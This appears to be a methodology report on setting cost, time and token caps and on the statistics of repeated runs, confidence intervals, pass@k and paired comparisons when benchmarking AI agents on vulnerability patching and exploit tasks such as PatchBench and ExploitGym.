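A cap prevents a stuck agent from spending without limit. It affects the score only if it stops runs that would otherwise have succeeded. That rarely happened in PatchBench, where the share of runs that used up their budget ranged from 0% for OpenHands with GPT-5 to 11.7% for Atlantis, a system from the US government's AI Cyber Challenge competition for automated security tools.

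Shen and colleagues then gave three agents up to $25 per task and saved a copy of each patch after every $5 of spending:

| Agent | Runs that used up $5 | Tasks solved with $5 | Tasks solved with $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.6% | 59.2% | 61.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.9% | 56.8% | 58.2% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.6% | 44.1% | 46.4% |

With five times the budget, the three agents together solved about 13 more tasks in 639 attempts. Codex made no further progress after $15. With $25, no agent ran out of money on more than 1.4% of the tasks, but many tasks remained unsolved.

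Patching agents probably gain little from more money because most of them treat the task as finished. Codex nearly always stopped the original crash, and the agent can't see the additional checks that its patch will later fail. An exploit agent without the flag clearly hasn't finished, so it has a reason to continue. A $5 cap that suits patching would be far too low for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, where its average successful run cost $22.99.

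A larger budget doesn't guarantee a better result. Atlantis runs four groups of sub-agents at once, and because the groups couldn't share one budget, Shen and colleagues gave each $5, for a total of $20. Atlantis solved 48.4% of the tasks, fewer than Codex did with $5. The researchers partly blame fixed procedures designed for older models, which use up money on repetitive steps and leave newer models less freedom to explore.

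On ExploitGym, extra time helped Claude Mythos Preview far more than Claude Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues gave both models up to six hours per task. Opus 4.6 levelled off within 30 minutes at roughly 15 successes. Mythos Preview gained quickly during the first hour and was still solving new tasks well after the second, with no clear plateau.

The standard two-hour limit was therefore longer than Opus 4.6 needed. Its average run lasted 67 minutes, so much of the cost came after it had stopped making progress. At its average rate of spending, a 30-minute cap would have kept the cost below $10 per run instead of $21.76, with almost the same score. The two-hour limit held down Mythos Preview's result of 157 successes, so the comparison at two hours understates the gap between the two models.

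The number of runs that reach the time cap doesn't by itself show whether the cap matters, because a model may use all its time without getting closer to a solution. In that case, a longer limit only costs more. With a two-hour limit, 36% of GPT-5.5's runs and 24% of Mythos Preview's ran out of time. Those shares justified testing a longer limit, but only the six-hour runs showed that Mythos Preview could use the extra time. Wang and colleagues didn't run GPT-5.5 for six hours because of the cost, so their results don't show how it would have compared.

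When many runs reach the cap and the number of successes is still rising at that point, the score reflects the budget more than the agent's ability. For example, it may show how many exploits a model can produce in two hours. That may be what a defender with two hours to respond wants to know, but it is a poor estimate of what the model can do eventually.

### How do different caps favour different models?

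Models do very different amounts of work within the same two-hour limit. The next table shows roughly how much each model would spend under a time cap and how long it could run under a spending cap, based on its average ExploitGym cost divided by its average running time. The results are approximate because spending usually speeds up as the history grows.

| Model | Average spending per minute | Running time for $5 | Cost of a full two hours |
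|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $0.49 | 10 minutes | $59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.33 | 15 minutes | $39 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.25 | 20 minutes | $29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.24 | 21 minutes | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.12 | 42 minutes | $14 |
| GLM-5.1 | $0.05 | 92 minutes | $6.50 |

**Time caps** favour models that respond quickly. GPT-5.5 averaged about 5.4 calls a minute and GLM-5.1 about 2.1, so GPT-5.5 could test more than twice as many ideas in the same time. GLM-5.1's average run lasted 118 of the 120 minutes allowed, so nearly all its runs must have reached the limit. Its total of four successes may therefore reflect the speed of the service as well as the skill of the model. A time cap also counts delays the agent didn't cause, such as a slow build, a busy host or a provider's rate limits.

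A $5 cap would favour GLM-5.1, whose successful runs cost $3.75 on average. GPT-5.5's successful runs cost about five times the cap on average, so the difference between the two scores would probably shrink. A dollar cap is reasonable for comparing what models achieve for the money, but it makes scores depend on prices, so the same model could score higher after a price cut. Caching also affects how much a model can do within the cap, so a harness that breaks the cache makes its model look weaker.

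A token cap doesn't depend on prices or on how fast the provider responds, but evaluators have to decide which tokens count. In the worked example, a cap of 5 million tokens that included cached input would stop the agent after about 90 requests. If the cap covered only fresh input and output, the agent would finish all 201 requests with most of its allowance left. Token caps also favour models that reason briefly, and because models divide text into tokens differently, the same source file may use more of one model's allowance than another's.

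Some harnesses limit the number of turns instead. This favours an agent that puts several commands into one script over one that runs them separately, even if both do the same work. A turn limit can also fail unnoticed. MobileCybench has turn counts for 62 runs that were set to take at most 30 turns. Of these, 60 went over, with a median of 74, because the ready-made agent programs didn't follow the setting. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the two-hour limit as the only effective budget.

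### Setting a cap

Evaluators can start with a small sample of tasks and a cap several times higher than they expect to need. They should record the time, tokens and money used to reach each success. If almost every success comes early, a lower cap will save money without changing the score much. The sample should include the strongest model in the study, because a cap based on a model like Opus 4.6 would have cut off Mythos Preview.

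Shen and colleagues saved the agent's work at regular intervals, which gives the score for every smaller cap without new runs. This works only if the agent would behave the same way under the smaller cap. If the prompt states the budget, an agent with $5 may hurry more than one with $25, so evaluators should leave the amount out of the prompt or test the smaller cap separately.

The harness has to enforce the cap from outside the agent's program and count spending by all sub-agents and helper models. It should check the total before each request and leave room for the next one, since a single request with a long history can cost a dollar or more if the cache has expired. A time limit should exclude time spent waiting for a provider that has run out of capacity, provided the rule is the same for every model.

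Evaluators also have to decide what to grade when a run reaches its cap. A patching agent edits files as it works, so there is usually something to test. An exploit agent may have a working attack that it hasn't submitted. In MobileCybench, ten runs scored zero because the agent didn't finish its exploit in time. Of the 66 runs with a refusal, 11 still succeeded because the agent had already saved its exploit or continued after refusing. Telling agents to save each working version reduces the number of successes lost when time runs out.

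A study that compares models can choose one main cap to suit its question and still record time, tokens and money for every run. Readers can then recalculate costs when prices change. They also need to know what share of each model's runs reached the cap, and how the number of successes changed with time or spending. A study of how dangerous a model could be needs a high cap, because the Mythos Preview results show that a two-hour test can miss exploits that a six-hour test would find.

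## How many runs can a study afford, and what can it conclude from them?

GPT-5.5 costs an average of $34.55 per run, so running it once on each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks costs about $31,000, and running it five times on each costs about $155,000. Running all six models with published costs takes about $90,000 for one run per task and about $450,000 for five.

Patching studies can afford more repeat runs than exploit studies. Running all 11 PatchBench agents five times on every task would cost about $32,500, roughly the price of one pass through ExploitGym with GPT-5.5.

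### What did ExploitGym's budget rule out?

Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per task, limited by time and cost, and they acknowledge that more attempts might have raised the success rates. A single attempt can't show whether GPT-5.5 can solve a task reliably or succeeded by luck, or whether a failed task was beyond the model or one it would solve half the time.

Cost also limited the six-hour runs to Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, so the comparison with GPT-5.5 stops at two hours.

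The researchers reran each model with standard defences, such as random memory placement, only on the tasks it had already solved without them. This took 369 reruns, instead of the 6,286 needed to test all seven models on every task. With the defences on, GPT-5.5's successes fell from 120 to 21 and Mythos Preview's from 157 to 45.

These lower numbers cover only the tasks the models had already solved with the defences off, so they aren't scores for all of ExploitGym with the defences on. The drop also exaggerates the effect of the defences, because some of the original successes were probably lucky and a second run would have failed on some of those tasks even with the defences off. Rerunning the solved tasks without the defences would have shown how much of the drop came from luck.

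### How uncertain is a single score?

GPT-5.5 solved 120 of 898 tasks, or 13.4%. For a success rate p on n tasks, the usual estimate of the uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error here is 1.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives 13.4% plus or minus 2.2 points. Intervals computed this way contain the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) defines the true value as the average score on a much larger, imaginary pool of similar tasks, and treats the benchmark as a random sample from that pool.

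Small benchmarks have much wider confidence intervals. Cybench and CVE-Bench have only 40 tasks each. If an agent solves 20 of 40 tasks, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

The standard formula can also fail on small benchmarks. If an agent solves none of 40 tasks, the formula gives 0% plus or minus 0, as if there were no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other methods for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. One common choice, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 0% to about 9% for this agent. That difference is important if the capability being tested is dangerous.

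The formula understates the uncertainty when tasks are related, because it treats each task as independent. ExploitGym's 520 userspace tasks come from 161 projects, and a model's familiarity with one project's code may improve its results on all of that project's bugs. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for similar results within a group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering tripled the standard error. If results within an ExploitGym project had a correlation of 0.3 (an illustrative figure), the margin of error for the userspace score would grow by about 30%.

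### Why do repeated runs give different scores?

An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, and a different set of tasks might have been easier or harder. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) calls the first source of variation prediction noise and the second data noise. Averaging repeated runs reduces prediction noise, but it can't show how the agent would do on other tasks.

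Models usually choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that scores still varied at zero, partly because servers don't do the arithmetic identically each time. In one pair of runs, the model's output was the same for 93 tokens and then differed slightly. One run then searched a single file and failed the task, while the other searched a whole directory and solved it.

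Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, using three open-weight models in two agent programs. They ran each configuration ten times. The best and worst scores from the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a gain of 2 or 3 points between single runs could easily be chance. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 in a single run, and much of that lead came from one task. The lead later fell to 0.0035, with a confidence interval that included zero.

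Some newer agents vary much less between runs. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a desktop computer. Astra solved 44 of the tasks at least once, and only two of its 220 runs on those tasks failed, so repeating the benchmark added almost no information about its score. But the tasks took about 90 seconds on average, and an exploit attempt that lasts an hour has more opportunities to go wrong.

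An agent's total score can also stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary. In *AgentLens* (2026), GLM-5.1 attempted each of 32 coding test cases five times. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16, yet the standard deviation of its overall score was less than 1 point on a 100-point scale. A study that lists which bugs an agent can exploit therefore needs repeated runs even if the total barely changes.

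### More tasks or more runs?

Suppose each task has its own probability of success. T is the variance of these probabilities between tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. With n tasks and k runs of each:

variance of the mean score = (T + W/k) / n

Extra runs per task reduce only the W/k part, while extra tasks reduce the whole expression. When computing a standard error from repeated runs, evaluators should first average the runs of each task. If they treat all n × k runs as independent, the confidence interval will be too narrow.

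For pass/fail results, T and W add up to p(1 − p), which is 0.116 for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym. One run per task isn't enough to separate T from W, so the examples below assume, for illustration, that T = 0.06 and W = 0.056.

With this split, five runs per task instead of one would narrow the margin from 2.2 to 1.7 points and raise the total cost by $124,000, to $155,000. If 4,490 similar tasks existed, one run on each would cost the same and narrow the margin to 1.0 point.

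The same split suggests that the defence test may overstate the effect of the defences. If GPT-5.5 repeated its 120 solved tasks with nothing changed, it would be expected to solve about 70 of them again. Measured from 70 instead of 120, the fall to 21 is smaller but still large.

New tasks aren't free, because someone has to build and check them. If each run costs c and each task costs s to set up, a budget B pays for B/(s + ck) tasks. Putting this number of tasks into the variance formula gives:

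variance = (T + W/k)(s + ck) / B = (Ts + Wc + Tck + Ws/k) / B

Only Tck and Ws/k depend on the number of runs. Tck grows with more runs and Ws/k shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

best k = √(Ws / (Tc))

With illustrative costs of $35 per run and $140 to set up a task, the best number of runs per task, k, is √(0.056 × 140 / (0.06 × 35)) = 1.9, or about two. The table shows what a budget of $31,500 would buy.

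| Runs per task | Cost per task | Number of tasks | Margin (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $175 | 180 | ±5.0 points |
| 2 | $210 | 150 | ±4.7 points |
| 5 | $315 | 100 | ±5.2 points |
| 10 | $490 | 64 | ±6.3 points |

One to five runs per task give nearly the same precision, so evaluators don't need exact values of T and W. The cost of setting up each task matters more. An existing benchmark costs almost nothing to set up, so if it is too large to run in full, it is best to run as many tasks as possible once each. If each task took 30 hours to prepare, as each MobileCybench application did, and preparation cost $60 an hour, about seven runs per task would be best.

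Evaluators can run a pilot to estimate T, the variance between tasks, and W, the variance between runs of the same task. A pilot of three GPT-5.5 runs on each of 40 ExploitGym tasks would cost about $4,100. The variance between the task averages overstates T by W/k, where k is the number of runs per task, so evaluators need to subtract W/k.

### When the tasks are fixed

Sometimes the question is only about the tasks in hand. A company might want to know how often an agent can exploit a particular list of bugs in its own products. The differences between tasks then no longer add uncertainty, because no other tasks matter:

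variance of the mean score = W / (nk)

Once the study includes every task, only repeated runs can make the result more precise. With the illustrative value of W, ExploitGym's margin would fall from 1.5 points with one run per task to 0.7 with five.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of a fixed benchmark are needed to detect a real improvement 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At the typical standard deviation they measured, 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point improvement takes 2 runs per agent, a 2-point improvement takes 9, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many runs.

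ExploitGym scores would vary less under the illustrative figures, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Detecting a 2-point difference would take three full runs per agent, which would cost about $93,000 for GPT-5.5 alone.

Sida Wang argues that most evaluations are meant to measure an ability that extends beyond their own questions. This is usually true of exploit benchmarks, since readers want to know about bugs that aren't in the set. When it is true, the wider margin is the right one to report. At the extreme, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) repeats a single coding task 52 times for each pairing it tests. This shows in detail how much results vary by chance on that task, but gives no evidence about differences between tasks.

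### Success within several attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If an agent has made m attempts and r of them succeeded, evaluators can estimate pass@k by counting the possible groups of k attempts that include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − r, k) / C(m, k)

Suppose one of five attempts succeeded. There are C(5, 3) = 10 possible groups of three attempts, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Of these groups, C(4, 3) = 4 contain only failures, so pass@3 is 60%. A simpler calculation uses the observed success rate of 20% and gives 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The simpler calculation is too low on average, while the counting formula is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero over many studies. The benchmark's pass@k is the average over all its tasks, and each task needs at least k runs.

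GPT-5.5 had only one run per task on ExploitGym, so its pass@5 could be anywhere from 13.4% to 51%. It would be 13.4% if the model always solves the same 120 tasks and no others, and 51% if every task has the same 13.4% chance of success.

Agents can solve far more tasks at least once than they solve every time. In one configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five, a measure called pass^k. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on 107 operations research tasks. The agent solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 all three times.

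Pass@k measures whether at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it suits an attacker who can retry and discard the exploits that fail. Five GPT-5.5 attempts at an average ExploitGym task would cost about $173. Pass@k overstates the danger if a failed attempt alerts the defender or crashes a system that the attacker can't restart, whereas ExploitGym agents can restart the system they attack.

A defender who ships one patch needs to know pass@1, the rate at which a single patch is correct. Generating five candidate patches helps only if the defender can recognise a correct one. This is hard without a benchmark's extra checks, because many wrong patches also stop the original crash. An automatic repair service that repeatedly handles similar bugs can also use pass^k, which measures consistency.

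### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task is more precise than comparing their total scores, because a hard task tends to lower both totals. This comparison is possible for the two strongest models on ExploitGym because Wang and colleagues report the overlap between them.

| | GPT-5.5 succeeded | GPT-5.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview succeeded | 91 | 66 |
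| Mythos Preview failed | 29 | 712 |

Only the 95 tasks on which the models had different results affect the gap. Mythos Preview leads by (66 − 29) / 898, or 4.1 points. The standard error of this paired difference is:

√(66 + 29 − (66 − 29)² / 898) / 898 = 1.1 points

The 95% interval for the lead is therefore 2.0 to 6.2 points. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks widens it to 0.8 to 7.5 points. Without pairing, the evaluators would need about 2.5 times as many tasks to get an interval as narrow as the paired one.

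Chance is therefore unlikely to explain Mythos Preview's lead, but the interval doesn't account for differences in how the researchers ran the models. Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, and only one judge checked its exploits.

Sida Wang's rule of thumb for planning, based on many pairs of models, is that the variance of a paired difference is about the same as the variance of one model's score. ExploitGym fits this fairly well, with a variance of 0.104 for the difference and 0.116 for GPT-5.5's score. With one run per task, a study on ExploitGym has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 3 points between two such models. By the same rule, a study on a benchmark with 40 tasks and scores near 50% could reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more.

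Pairing works better with repeated runs. Sida Wang calculates that a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Agents may not gain as much, and the extra runs would be expensive on ExploitGym. Pairing alone requires no extra runs, provided that papers publish the result for each task.

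### Choosing tasks adaptively

Evaluators can also save money by running only the tasks most informative about an agent. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *SecProbe* with 353 generated tasks in which agents find and repair vulnerabilities. They budget about $5,000 for model calls to run every task once with each combination of nine models and two agent programs, or about $0.79 per run.

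SecProbe uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The model estimates an ability θ for each agent, and a difficulty β and a discrimination α for each task:

probability of success = σ(α(θ − β))

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Discrimination measures how sharply a task separates stronger agents from weaker ones. Among tasks with the same discrimination, the most informative is one the agent has about a 50% chance of solving, since a near-certain success or failure adds little information about the agent's ability.

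After each batch, Luo and colleagues update the estimates, look for levels of ability that many agents share but few tasks measure well, and choose or generate tasks suited to those levels. Starting from the same 150 tasks, they reached their target precision with 244 tasks this way, compared with 328 when they generated tasks at random and 346 when they generated them all at once.

A separate test is more relevant to evaluators who already have a benchmark. The researchers used six models to estimate task difficulties, then tested the other three. Adaptive selection needed 140 tasks to come close to the ability estimate from all 353, while random selection needed 181.

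That saves 41 runs per agent, worth about $32 at SecProbe's average price and about $1,400 at GPT-5.5's price on ExploitGym. But the difficulty estimates come from running six models in two agent programs on the full set, which takes 4,236 runs. Adaptive selection therefore saves money only for a benchmark that evaluators will use on many later agents.

Adaptive selection also biases the share of selected tasks that an agent solves, because it avoids tasks that are very easy or very hard for that agent. Evaluators have to report the agent's estimated ability instead, which depends on the statistical model being right.

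The basic model gives each agent a single ability. That would fit ExploitGym poorly, because Mythos Preview did better there on ordinary programs and V8, while GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel. When Luo and colleagues let agents' strengths vary by programming language and type of vulnerability, the ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.98). A single ability therefore seems adequate for ranking agents on SecProbe, but one model generated all of SecProbe's tasks, and real bugs may vary more.

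Some models score too closely to rank even when a study runs the full set of tasks. In the same agent program, GLM-5.3 solved 100 of the 353 tasks (28%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92 (26%), but each score has a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points. The totals alone don't show which model is better, though comparing their results task by task might.

SecProbe also used repeated runs to test whether the researchers could control task difficulty, without repeating the whole benchmark. They made easy, medium and hard versions of 30 tasks and ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on each version, for a total of 450 runs. Its success rate was 44.0% on the easy versions, 27.3% on the medium versions and 13.3% on the hard versions.

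### Running a subset or stopping early

A random subset of tasks gives an unbiased estimate of the full benchmark score, with a wider margin of error. Running a quarter of ExploitGym, about 225 tasks, would cost about $7,800 with GPT-5.5 and double the margin to 4.5 points. Drawing the same share of the userspace, V8 and kernel tasks keeps the mix of difficulty close to that of the full benchmark.

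A subset of tasks chosen for convenience can be misleading. Evaluators who run the cheapest tasks first may get mostly easy ones, or tasks on which the agents hardly differ.

In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed completed benchmarks to find what share of the tasks was needed to reach the same conclusion as the full run about which of two agents was better. A partial run was sufficient if it rarely gave the wrong answer, covered every group of tasks and left at most 25% of comparisons undecided. AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, needed 15% of its tasks. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and SWE-bench Lite did not meet the standard even at 95%.

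The limit on undecided comparisons matters because a method can look accurate by deciding only the easy cases. Requiring a lead of 5 or 10 points, instead of any lead, reduced the share of SWE-bench Lite needed. But Huang compares partial runs only with the completed benchmark, whose result may also depend on luck if each agent ran only once.

Stopping as soon as one agent appears to be ahead creates another bias, because each check of the results is another chance to mistake random variation for a real lead. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level, the risk of a false alarm rises to about 14%. Sequential tests avoid this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. Evaluators who don't use one should fix the number of tasks and runs before seeing any results, and run the tasks in random order so that the completed ones are still a fair sample if the money runs out.
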